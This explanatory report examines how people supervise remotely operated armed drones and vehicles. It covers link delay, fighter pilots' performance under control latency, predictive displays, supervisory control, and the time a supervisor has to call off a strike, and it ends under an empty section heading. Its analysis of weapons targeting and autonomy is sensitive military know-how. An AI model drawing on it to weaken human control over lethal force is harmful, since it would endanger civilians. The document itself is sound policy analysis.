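# Human supervision, delay and survivability in remotely operated weapons with AI

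## How people control weapons from a distance

A remotely operated platform is an uncrewed aircraft, vehicle or vessel that people control or supervise without being aboard. It may carry weapons or be a weapon itself. The people in charge may be a few kilometres behind a front line or on another continent, and they rely mainly on the platform's cameras and other sensors to see what is happening around it. A control link by radio, satellite or cable carries pictures to them and commands back to the platform. Software already does some of the work along this path, and people disagree about how much more it should do.

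The United States tried launching munitions from remotely piloted aircraft in the early 1970s, according to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). One of those aircraft was abandoned partly because the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 treated it as a cruise missile, so it would have counted towards the American limit. Work resumed two decades later. A Predator drone fired a Hellfire missile in a test in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan before the end of that year. By 2021 at least 20 countries had armed drones. In Ukraine, drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

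### The platforms

The MQ-9 Reaper is the best-known long-endurance armed drone. It is a propeller aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan that carries guided missiles and bombs and can stay up for most of a day or longer. A small team near the runway launches and lands it. For most of the flight, a pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground control station that may be thousands of kilometres away, with an intelligence coordinator beside them.

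The pilot of a small, single-use attack drone is usually a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres from the target. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles or on a screen and steers the drone into the target. A radio link or a thin optical fibre that unspools behind the drone connects it to the pilot.

A loitering munition waits over an area for a target and destroys itself in the strike. Flight time and speed vary widely. Among those that Barrie and colleagues list in Azerbaijan's arsenal, the Turkish Kargu flies for 15 minutes at up to 72 km/h, and the Israeli Harop for nine hours at up to 416 km/h. A Kargu's operator has little time to consult anyone during the flight, and the information used to launch a Harop can be out of date by the time it strikes.

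People also control armed boats and ground vehicles remotely. Ukraine has steered boats full of explosives at Russian warships in the Black Sea. In *Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems*, Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues write that Russia's Marker ground robot can fire and can tell civilians from enemy troops. The second ability would be remarkable, and a commander would want test results before relying on it.

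Some uncrewed aircraft fly with crewed ones and take orders from a pilot in the air nearby, which shortens the link but adds to the work in the cockpit. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army's acting secretary, in guidance of 1 October 2026, included such teaming and autonomous combat vehicles among the systems to field faster by fiscal year 2028.

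### One attack, from sensor to impact

Suppose a Reaper crew is following a pickup truck. The camera under the aircraft's nose films the truck, and onboard equipment compresses the video and sends it to a satellite. The satellite relays the video to the ground, and it appears on the crew's screens moments later.

People must now judge whether this is the truck described in the intelligence report, who is in it, who is walking beside the road, and whether the law of war and the crew's orders permit an attack. The coordinator brings in other sources, and a commander elsewhere may have to give permission. If the attack goes ahead, the pilot's command travels back along the link and the aircraft releases the missile, which flies to the target. With a laser-guided missile, the crew keeps a laser spot on the truck until impact. They can still move the spot away if the link works and they notice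 a reason to do so in time.

Jagarlamudi and colleagues, who study how a system comes to understand a situation, divide the first half of this chain into data collection, transmission, processing and decision-making. They note that the processing can happen on the platform or on distant computers. For an attack, the second half matters just as much, because conditions keep changing while the command travels and the missile flies.

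Latency is the delay on the link, and it comes in two parts: the one-way delay between an event and its display to the operator, and the one-way delay between a command and its effect. Round-trip latency is the sum of the two. If the picture takes *p* seconds to reach the screen, the command *c* seconds to take effect and the missile *f* seconds to arrive, then at impact the newest picture that the crew had when it gave the order is

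*p* + *c* + *f*

seconds old. On a satellite link *p* and *c* are noticeable, and *f* can be larger than both. A commander who gives permission on the strength of a still image adds the whole length of that conversation. A child who walks up to the truck within those seconds was not in the picture on which anyone decided.

### Where software can act

A weapon can be automatic in some functions and manual in others, so calling it "autonomous" means little unless the function is specified. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person has chosen its target. They describe the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun as the reverse case, in which motion detectors pick out targets and people handle the other functions.

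For the Reaper crew and its truck, AI could enter at several points:

- Navigation: software flies the route and holds the orbit, so that nobody has to steer by hand.
- Detection: software marks objects in the video that look like vehicles or people.
- Tracking: software keeps the camera on one truck through traffic and dust, and follows it when it turns off the road.
- Target recommendation: software puts forward this truck as a likely target, perhaps with a score or at the top of a ranked list.
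- Target selection: software settles on this truck as the thing to attack.

Jagarlamudi and colleagues, citing other publications, report that the Reaper can already detect and track objects of interest with onboard AI. The crew still fires the weapon.

The same software may be used to recommend targets or to select them. The difference is whether a person has to agree before anything happens, and how much judgement goes into that agreement. In a statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States said that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has full control but exercises hardly any judgement. It used this example to argue for the word "judgment" over "control", since designers can build judgement into a weapon beforehand. The example also suggests that a rule requiring only a click offers little protection,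 because an operator can click by reflex.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which military writers shorten to OODA. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it.

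Officials and researchers use these phrases more loosely than that. Jagarlamudi and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a commander receives input from autonomous systems, sends back commands or feedback and keeps final authority, a definition that would also cover much supervision. The US military's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, is closer to the strict sense. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes present practice and does not specify which decisions count as critical.

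### The American categories

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its glossary has no "loop" terms, such as "human in the loop."

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A group must be a particular set of targets, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model. Software can do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, ranking the selected ones, and timing the shot. It can also provide terminal guidance, which is onboard steering in the last part of an attack, without further operator input.

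An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that people can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous, not semi-autonomous. A weapon's category also determines whether it needs special approval from senior officials.

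The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. Under that wording, a small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way into the target may well be exempt. If the same drone had software for the final approach, the directive would cover it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

A homing missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the user's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how recent the operator's information was. If the selected tanks have left and an ambulance has arrived, a missile that attacks the ambulance is still formally semi-autonomous, even though nobody chose that target.

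Others define autonomy much more strictly. Barrie and colleagues reserve the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for a machine that carries out a mission in a complex environment with no human support after deployment, recognises legitimate targets and can call off an attack that would kill too many civilians. A crude weapon that hits whatever matches a stored pattern is autonomous under the American definition but not under theirs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap. This gap has already mattered in business. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out "fully autonomous weapons". The directive's glossary has no entry for that phrase.

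The definitions above use the directive's January 2023 wording, which may have changed already or may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

### One flight, several categories

The Department of Defense expressly allows weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and puts them through the approval process for autonomous weapons. A hypothetical loitering munition of this kind has a camera and a sensor that homes in on radar signals. The operator first selects one radar vehicle on the screen, then breaks off the attack because people are standing next to it. Later the operator switches the munition to a mode in which it searches for any radar of a given type inside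 a set area, and the link then fails.

| Point in the flight | Who selects the target | Position of the human | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the chosen radar vehicle | The operator | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Hunt for any radar of one type, with a working link | The munition | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The same hunt after the link fails | The munition | Out of the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous, by design |

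The last row, where the link is broken, is hard to classify. The American category depends on how engineers designed the weapon and how its users intend to employ it, so a broken link does not change it. The loop terms describe what a person can do at a given moment, and while the link is broken the person can do nothing. The munition then follows instructions stored on board before launch, which might make it return, ditch or keep hunting. People still control the munition through these instructions, but they wrote them earlier, when they knew less about the scene.

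### Three demands that pull against each other

To control a weapon remotely in real time, a person needs a working communications link and an up-to-date view of the situation. Distance, terrain and enemy jamming can cut off either one, and a supervisor whose video has frozen can't effectively supervise the weapon.

A platform that makes its own decisions does not need the link to make them. It can react in a fraction of a second and carry on through an interruption, which is the strongest argument for autonomy in a fast fight. The April doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. But removing the delay also removes the coordinator's phone call and the commander's doubts, and the platform then depends on its own sensors, which detect only what is in front of them and can misidentify it. Weather alone can defeat the sensors. Barrie and colleagues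 note that in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, drones that had done great damage elsewhere played little part in the battle for the city of Susha because conditions were poor.

When the picture is unclear, the cautious choice is to wait for a better one. Waiting mostly just uses fuel if the enemy has no air defences, but it keeps the aircraft within reach of radars and missiles if the enemy has them. Taking the time to be sure then reduces survivability, which is a platform's ability to avoid or withstand attack and complete its mission. Barrie and colleagues judge that drones from the counter-insurgency years are far less suited to such contested airspace. The Reaper, which is slow and built to linger, has suffered losses there.

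Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen another. A commander who insists on a second look keeps the drone in danger for longer. Pulling it back to safety may lose the view needed for the second look, and handing the attack to onboard software saves time but removes the second look. Better links, better sensors and cheaper platforms ease the conflict by different amounts. An expendable drone, for instance, makes the risk of waiting acceptable but doesn't fix a frozen picture.

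## Delay in the control link and its effect on operators

The picture delay *p* and the command delay *c* in the sum for the missile strike are each made up of many smaller delays. Engineers can shorten some of these, but physics limits how short the rest can be.

### Where the time goes

A camera that shoots 30 frames a second takes a new one every 33 milliseconds (ms), so an event can wait that long before any frame records it. An encoder then compresses the video, because raw video would swamp the radio link. It mainly stores the differences between frames, and some encoders hold frames back to compare them. Encryption adds a little more. After the trip by satellite, ground networks carry the data on to the control station, sometimes in a queue behind other traffic. There, equipment decrypts and decompresses the video, often keeps a few frames in reserve so that the picture doesn't stutter,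 and waits for the screen to refresh. Written as a sum:

*p* = capture + compression + encryption + propagation + ground networks + decoding and display

A command takes the same path back, without the camera and the video encoder. Its delay *c* is the time from when the operator moves the stick to when the aircraft responds. This includes the lag between the control surfaces moving and a heavy aircraft starting to roll.

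Distance can be the smallest source of delay in a control link. *AirSwarm* (2025), a project on cheap drones for research, reports measurements on a small DJI Tello hovering 10 metres from its controller. Radio waves travel that far in about 33 billionths of a second, but the video took 175 ms on average, mostly because of compression, decompression and the limited capacity of the Wi-Fi link. Commands, which contain far less data, averaged 26 ms. According to *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training* (2025), the network usually adds the most delay over longer distances, and it also makes the total delay fluctuate.

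Delay can differ greatly between the two directions of a control link. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports remote-driving tests over a real wireless network in which commands took about 100 ms to reach the vehicle and feedback took about 300 ms to return. A quoted latency of 300 ms for such a system could be mistaken for the delay of the whole loop when it covers only the feedback.

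Speeding up one part of a remote-control system can remove only the delay that part causes. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends that designers of remotely operated robots work on signal filtering, the robot's own movement and the visual feedback before trying to speed up computation. Similarly, a faster computer aboard a Reaper would not shorten the delay from its satellite link.

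### The distance to the satellite

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot and a ground antenna can keep pointing at it. A signal has to go up to it and down again in each direction. At the speed of light that takes

2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 s one way

and 0.48 s for the round trip. This assumes that the aircraft and the ground station are both directly under the satellite. If both were at the edge of its view, the one-way figure would be 0.28 s. For a satellite at 550 km the same sum gives about 4 ms one way, before any time that the signal spends passing between satellites or through cables on the ground.

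The table shows how far a car moves in each case at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

| Link | One-way delay | Round-trip delay | Car's movement in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 10 km, propagation only | 0.03 ms | 0.07 ms | 1 mm |
| Satellite at 550 km, propagation only | 4 ms | 7 ms | 11 cm |
| Geostationary satellite, propagation only | 0.24 s | 0.48 s | 7 m |
| Satellite-controlled aircraft, reported total | 0.25 to 1.0 s | 0.5 to 2.0 s | 7.5 to 30 m |

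The reported total comes from *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022), by David Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The paper takes its one-way range from a 2005 Dutch report, and the table doubles that range to give the round-trip figures. The upper round-trip figure agrees with a more recent estimate by a serving Reaper pilot, who told Thirtyacre (2021), for *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, that the round trip takes at most 2.0 s. The lower one-way figure of 0.25 s is harder to believe for video sent over a geostationary satellite, because propagation alone would take 0.24 s and leave almost no time for compression, which took more than 0.1 s on the Tello.

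Civil aviation researchers use similar figures. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) studied radio calls between drone pilots and air traffic controllers, and assumed one-way voice delays of 400 ms over ground-based links, 900 ms by satellite and 2,000 ms over long satellite links. All three exceed the 390 ms that the US Federal Aviation Administration then allowed.

With a round trip of 2 s, a command aimed at the spot where the car appears on the screen takes effect when the car is 30 m further on, or about six car lengths. This delay adds to the time the operator needs to judge whether the car is a lawful target, which is far longer than 2 s.

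### Why a second crew used to land the Reaper

An aircraft landing at 50 m/s covers 100 m during a 2 s round-trip signal delay. If a gust tips a wing near the runway, the pilot has to correct it in much less than 2 s. For years the US Air Force avoided the problem by keeping a launch and recovery crew at the airfield. These pilots flew the take-off over a direct radio link, handed the aircraft to the distant crew for the mission and took it back for the landing.

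Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* describes how US Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Pioneer and Predator drones to find the point at which delay makes operators lose control. The Navy wanted to use the results in latency standards for situations such as shipboard landing and recovery, where the margin for error is smallest.

Automatic landing removed the need for most of that precise steering. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, announced in *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B* (2018) that a newer model had taken off, landed and taxied under satellite control. *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021), by the 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron, describes the Air Force's own tests with the Reaper in July 2021. A crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada controlled a Reaper that took off from Creech, 90 km away, landed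 at a base in New Mexico and returned. The commands went by satellite even between Nellis and Creech.

The published procedure had required the aircraft to taxi along the runway first so that the crew could mark reference points electronically. In the tests, the crew took those points from imagery on one day and from the aircraft's targeting camera on the next, so the Reaper could land at an airfield where no Reaper had been before. The pilots and sensor operators had never taken off or landed a Reaper.

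Engineers dealt with the satellite delay in MQ-9 takeoffs and landings by moving the task that couldn't tolerate it onto the aircraft. An autopilot reads the instruments and corrects the flight path without waiting for the crew in Nevada, who mark the runway and supervise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* cites an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the system still needs people to ensure safety of flight. The link is still as slow as before, so if a vehicle drives onto the runway, the crew will see it late and their order to climb away will reach the aircraft late.

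Reaper deployments used to need about 55 maintainers, along with ground control stations and other equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With this practice, 10 maintainers were enough in a later exercise in North Dakota. The Air Force was still expanding the practice in February 2024, when a Reaper landed at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina for the first time. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper lands at Shaw AFB in historic first* (2024) presents the flight as a proof of concept.

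Landing suits this solution unusually well, because a runway stays where the crew marked it. The people and vehicles around a target move.

### Why people overshoot

An operator steering by video gives a command, watches how the machine responds and corrects it. With a delay in that loop, the operator corrects an error that has already changed. For example, when the machine has turned far enough but the picture still shows it short of the mark, the operator keeps turning, overshoots and has to steer back. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports this overshooting and reverse correction in simulated tests in which people moved a robot's hand to targets 2, 4 and 8 cm in size. Added delay was especially harmful in fine tasks.

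A standard equation for delayed corrections shows why the trouble can begin so abruptly. Let *x* be the error, *T* the round-trip delay including the operator's reaction time, and *k* the strength of the correction. If the operator always corrects in proportion to the error on the screen, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

and the error dies away only if *k* × *T* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that value each correction comes so late that it feeds the next error, and the swings grow. With *T* at 0.5 s the operator can correct at a strength of up to 3.1 per second. With *T* at 2 s the limit drops to about 0.8, so the operator has to steer four times more gently. Pilots call the growing swings pilot-induced oscillation. Real people can do better than the equation because they anticipate, but only when they have some idea of what will happen next.

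### Dogfights with delayed controls

Thirtyacre tested this on 29 fighter pilots, who are very good at anticipating and flew aircraft such as the F-15, F-16, F-22 and F-35. Each fought 12 close-range duels in a virtual-reality simulator, for a total of 348 engagements. Software delayed their control inputs by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 s to represent the total round-trip delay. The pilots didn't know which delay they had, and Thirtyacre varied the order so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one delay.

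Half of the duels began with the two aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 450 knots. The others began with the aircraft side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots. A computer flew the opponent and tried to shoot the pilot down.

Thirtyacre scored each duel from −1 to 1 using two angles, one between the attacker's nose and the line to the target, and the other between the target's nose and the line to the attacker. The score is 1 when the attacker is directly behind the target and pointing at it (angles of 0° and 180°), and −1 when the positions are reversed. A score near zero means neither side has a clear advantage. He averaged three scores taken 15 seconds apart near the end of each duel, because his expert advisers found that a single reading gave inconsistent results.

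His dissertation gives the average scores for 28 pilots. He excluded another pilot because that pilot had lost sight of the opponent in several duels and sometimes hit the ground.

| Round-trip delay | High-speed duels | Low-speed duels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 s | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 s | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 s | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.0 s | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 s | 0.133 | 0.189 |

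With a delay of 0.25 s, the loss was not statistically significant, and many pilots didn't notice the delay. Both averages fell slightly, though, and a test with 28 people can miss a small effect. At 1.25 s the losses were clear, at 0.406 in the high-speed duels and 0.470 in the low-speed ones. In an earlier field test, three expert pilots also tried delays of 1.5 to 2.0 s. They experienced severe pilot-induced oscillation and flew into the ground several times, so the main experiment went no higher than 1.25 s.

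Thirtyacre concludes that round-trip delays up to 0.25 s are acceptable for an aircraft flown by hand and that delays above 1.25 s are not. A signal's round trip through a geostationary satellite takes 0.48 s, nearly twice the acceptable limit, before compression and encryption add further delay. At 2.0 s, the upper end of the reported range, his experts could barely fly the aircraft.

The high-speed scores hardly changed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 s. According to Thirtyacre, this is because a pilot in a fast duel can hold one long turn in the same plane and adjust only how hard to pull. In the slow duels, pilots had to roll constantly from one direction to another, and they could overshoot on each roll. Some rolled so far that they ended up facing the opposite way from the one they wanted. At delays of 0.75 s or more, the lag in the throttle and speed brakes also made their airspeed swing.

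He also observed that as the delay grew, pilots spent most of their time working out and correcting their own manoeuvres, and only occasionally went back to watching the opponent. This matters more for armed drones than the scores do, because a drone pilot in the same state would have little attention left for people walking towards a truck. It helps that the Reaper has a sensor operator who can keep watching while the pilot flies, but the pilot of a small attack drone usually does both jobs.

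### How far the study reaches

The pilots had a better simulated aircraft, pulling up to 11 times the force of gravity against a maximum of 7.3 for the computer's aircraft, and they often used that advantage to escape from a bad position. This is one reason their average score stayed positive, so Thirtyacre asks readers to focus on how far scores fell with delay, not on the scores themselves. A plausible extrapolation is that, between equal aircraft and equal pilots, a score near zero would fall to about −0.4 in a high-speed duel, which would probably mean defeat.

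Other features made the test easier than reality. The whole delay was between the controls and the simulator, so the pilots always saw their opponent's current position. On a real link, the image of the opponent is delayed too, and in his dissertation Thirtyacre describes results obtained without that image delay as a best case. The delay also never varied within a duel, and the opponent sometimes behaved predictably. However, the pilots had only ten minutes of practice, which made the test harder. One of them averaged 0.668 at the longest delay, higher than the group's average with no delay, so training might recover some of the loss.

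The simulation measured whether a pilot could get behind another aircraft and stay there. It included no sensors or weapons, so it provides no evidence about whether a crew working with a delay would recognise that it had the wrong truck. A Reaper circling a village at a steady height also requires far less manual flying than a dogfight, and its autopilot can do most of the flying.

### Move and wait

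In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied remote manipulation for NASA and delayed people's control signals by up to 3.2 s. According to Thirtyacre, their subjects made a small move, waited to see the result and then made the next one. This "move and wait" strategy prevents the swings that occur when operators correct errors before the picture is up to date. If a task takes *n* moves and the round-trip delay is *T*, the waiting adds roughly *n* × *T*, so ten moves with a 2 s delay take about 20 s longer.

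Other work that Thirtyacre reviews puts the switch to a move-and-wait strategy at delays of more than about 1 s. Operators of an undersea robot could still do basic manoeuvres with round-trip delays of up to 1.5 s, but they needed much more attention and more time. Operators can wait mostly when the machine and its surroundings stay still. A ground robot can stop between moves, but a fixed-wing aircraft would fall. Thirtyacre's pilots committed to a manoeuvre and completed it before looking up, which he regards as a moving version of the strategy.

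Waiting helps even less with a moving target. A 1957 tracking experiment by J. E. Conklin found that performance fell with longer delays and with less predictable paths. Subjects needed to predict where the target would go, which an operator cannot do when a driver turns without warning.

In 2018, David Gorsich and colleagues studied ground vehicles at speeds above 25 mph, since most earlier work had used very slow machines. As the delay rose from 0 to 1 s, steering errors grew exponentially and average speed fell exponentially. Trained drivers showed no significant loss of performance at a delay of 0.2 s, which is close to Thirtyacre's result for aircraft.

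Newer experiments find the first clear losses at about the same delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under six levels of system delay. Their speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaces the person with software that keeps a simulated car in its lane. Across 180 runs, the software worked with a one-way video delay of up to 150 ms but was failing rapidly by 225 ms. Delaying the commands as well made the software fail sooner.

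That sudden collapse is more typical of the equation for delayed corrections than of people, who can slow down when they notice that they are losing control. The software couldn't adapt like this, and the simulation left out traffic, lost data and fluctuating delay. Still, the signal's travel time through a geostationary satellite alone delays the video by 0.24 s one way, which is already above that range.

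The experiments measure delay in different ways, and the task matters at least as much as the length of the delay, so "about a quarter of a second" should not be treated as a universal limit. An operator reaching for a 2 cm target can tolerate a very different delay from one holding a wide turn at 450 knots. The experiments do support the conclusion that direct steering suffers at delays that are unavoidable over a geostationary link.

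A changing delay is harder for operators to handle than a constant one, which they can learn and allow for. When the delay keeps changing, they can't tell whether the machine is slow to respond or has stopped responding, and studies cited by Thirtyacre find that performance drops. The average delay on a specification sheet doesn't show when delays are longer or when the link fails. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025), a simulation of remotely piloted high-performance aircraft, considers message delay together with the probability that the link is available and stays up.

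### Showing a predicted picture

If the delay can't be removed, a computer can try to show the operator what the scene looks like now. The simplest predictive display uses the platform's last known position and speed to draw the platform where it should be when the command arrives. Thirtyacre suggests a predictive display to help his pilots, who overshot their rolls. It would use the pilot's latest input, the known delay and the aircraft's performance to mark on the screen where the roll would end if the pilot acted to stop it at that moment.

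*Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a related tool from control engineering, the Smith predictor. A computer beside the operator runs a model of the distant machine and its surroundings, and the model gives the operator immediate feedback. If the model is right, this in effect takes the link out of the fast feedback loop.

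According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), early predictive displays used geometry to shift and redraw the image, whereas recent ones use neural networks to generate the next video frames. *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training* claims that such prediction can reduce the delay a user perceives to almost zero. However, the newest information on the screen is still as old as it would be without prediction.

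An aircraft's computer has the aircraft's speed and the pilot's commands, so it can predict the aircraft's motion well, but it has no information about what a truck driver intends to do. If the display assumes the truck moves at a constant speed and the driver brakes with a deceleration of *a*, the error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². At 4 m/s², the error is 2 m after one second and 8 m after two. A person who came out of a doorway during the delay isn't in any frame that has arrived, so a prediction could include that person only by luck.

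A smooth generated image is dangerous because it looks current, whereas a grainy, late one at least gives the operator a reason to doubt it. A small error in a generated image may not matter for steering, but a crew deciding whether a road is clear of civilians would need to know which parts the camera recorded and which parts software filled in.

Predicting the operator's view is hardest when the scene is changing. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* notes that methods for generating future views have mostly been developed in structured environments, without tests of how well the predictions match the timing of events in changing scenes. An older set of Dutch studies on drones, *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, combined prediction with graphical overlays and a camera that follows the operator's head. These aids made up for only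 part of what the operators lost to slow, coarse video.

A different viewpoint can also help operators cope with delay. In *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026), operators steered an underwater vehicle with communication delays of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 s. Some had the ordinary view from the vehicle, some had that view plus warning vibrations, and some saw the vehicle from outside in a computer reconstruction of the site. At 0.5 s, the ordinary view alone led to more collisions than either alternative. At 1.0 s, the outside view gave the fastest completion times, probably because operators could see where the vehicle was relative to its surroundings. A similar view could help a drone pilot stay clear of a hillside. It would be less useful for following a pickup truck through a market, because a reconstruction is most reliable for things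 that haven't moved.

### Giving goals instead of steering

The other way to deal with delay is to depend less on the link. An operator can choose a destination for the machine and leave the steering to onboard software. Engineers call this supervisory control, and Sheridan was writing about it for undersea vehicles by 1978. Mars rovers are the extreme case. A signal takes between 8.6 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, according to figures cited by Thirtyacre, so controllers on Earth cannot react in time to stop a rover before it reaches a hazard. Instead, they send each rover a list of instructions at the start of the day.

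Some forms of control fall in between. In one form of shared control that Thirtyacre describes, the operator keeps moving a "go-to" point and the vehicle plans its own path there. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* describes other systems that work out the robot's current position from late measurements and prevent collisions on the way. The Reaper's automatic landing is another example. A one-second delay that would ruin hand steering may barely matter in these systems, because the instruction stays valid for longer than a second.

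An instruction can still go out of date. "Fly to this crossroads" remains reasonable for minutes, but "attack the vehicle at this crossroads" can become wrong as soon as another vehicle pulls up. The operator may also lose track of what the machine is doing, and a last-minute command to stop is delayed by the same link that made steering impossible.

In his dissertation, Thirtyacre suggests that a human pilot could bring a future uncrewed fighter into a good position and let software finish the attack once the radar has reliable data. If an enemy then jams or deceives the radar, the pilot would have to resume manual control at a critical moment in the fight, with a delay on every input and little recent practice. He also recommends automating airspeed, which doesn't require such a takeover and seems much safer.

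### Drones and robotaxis

Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who heads the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University, sees the same difficulties in self-driving taxis. She studied drone supervision early on by sitting beside operators in their trailers. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she says the military had to learn lessons about latency, poorly designed controls, workload, training and planning for emergencies.

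In one reported example of latency, a remote operator saw a yellow traffic light in the video from a Waymo taxi and told the car to turn left, but the light at the junction was already red. This was supervisory control, since the operator gave an instruction and the car's software did the driving, yet the delay still led to a traffic violation. A commander's approval of a strike can also be out of date when it arrives, and the consequences would be worse.

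Cummings thinks moving Waymo's remote assistants closer than the Philippines would help. The shorter distance alone would save a modest amount of time. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so 11,000 km of cable adds about 55 ms each way. Cutting that delay is worthwhile, but moving the staff wouldn't reduce the delays in the mobile phone network or in processing the car's video.

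The control station can also cause errors even when operators have up-to-date information. Axios mentions a case in which drone operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Supervising too many vehicles overwhelms an operator in a crisis, while a quiet shift makes the same person bored and less alert. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes a simulated four-hour drive in which people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, although they were driving the whole time.

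The comparison between self-driving cars and drones has limits. Cummings tells Physics Today that when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators, and the city ended up in gridlock. That was a serious failure of planning, but a drone is in more danger while it waits for an answer, because it has to keep flying, perhaps within range of someone trying to shoot it down.

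## How much time a supervisor needs to intervene

Suppose a missile is flying towards a parked truck and a child walks up to the truck. The crew can save the child only if the picture reaches the screen, somebody notices the child and decides to stop the attack, and the command reaches the missile while it can still turn away. The intervention window is the part of that time in which people can think:

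*W* = *I* − *p* − *c* − *r*

Here *I* is the time from the child's appearance to impact, *p* and *c* are the one-way delays of the picture and the command, and *r* is the time the weapon needs to respond.

If the child appears 10 s before impact, the round-trip delay is 2 s and the missile needs 1 s to respond, the crew has 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 s to notice, understand and decide. The response time must include moving the point of impact far enough away, which takes longer than starting to turn. Moving it by 50 m takes about 1.4 s if the missile can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s², and about 2.2 s at 20 m/s². If the link has failed, no command arrives and the crew has no time to intervene.

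The table keeps the 10 s and the missile's 1 s, and compares a slow link with a very fast one for supervisors who need different amounts of time to intervene.

| Time the person needs | Result with a 2 s round trip | Result with a 0.1 s round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 4 s to spare | 5.9 s to spare |
| 8 s | 1 s too late | 0.9 s to spare |
| 20 s | 13 s too late | 11.1 s too late |

The faster link changes the outcome only in the middle row. Cutting 1.9 s from the delay greatly helps a pilot steering by hand, but a supervisor who needs 20 s to work out what is on the screen still misses the deadline by 11 s. An earlier warning or a clearer display would help that supervisor more.

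If the supervisor does not decide in time, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop attacks. Holding fire is usually the safer default when the target is a truck. But a ship that holds fire against an incoming missile may be lost, which is why air defences have had automatic firing modes for decades.

### Noticing, understanding and deciding

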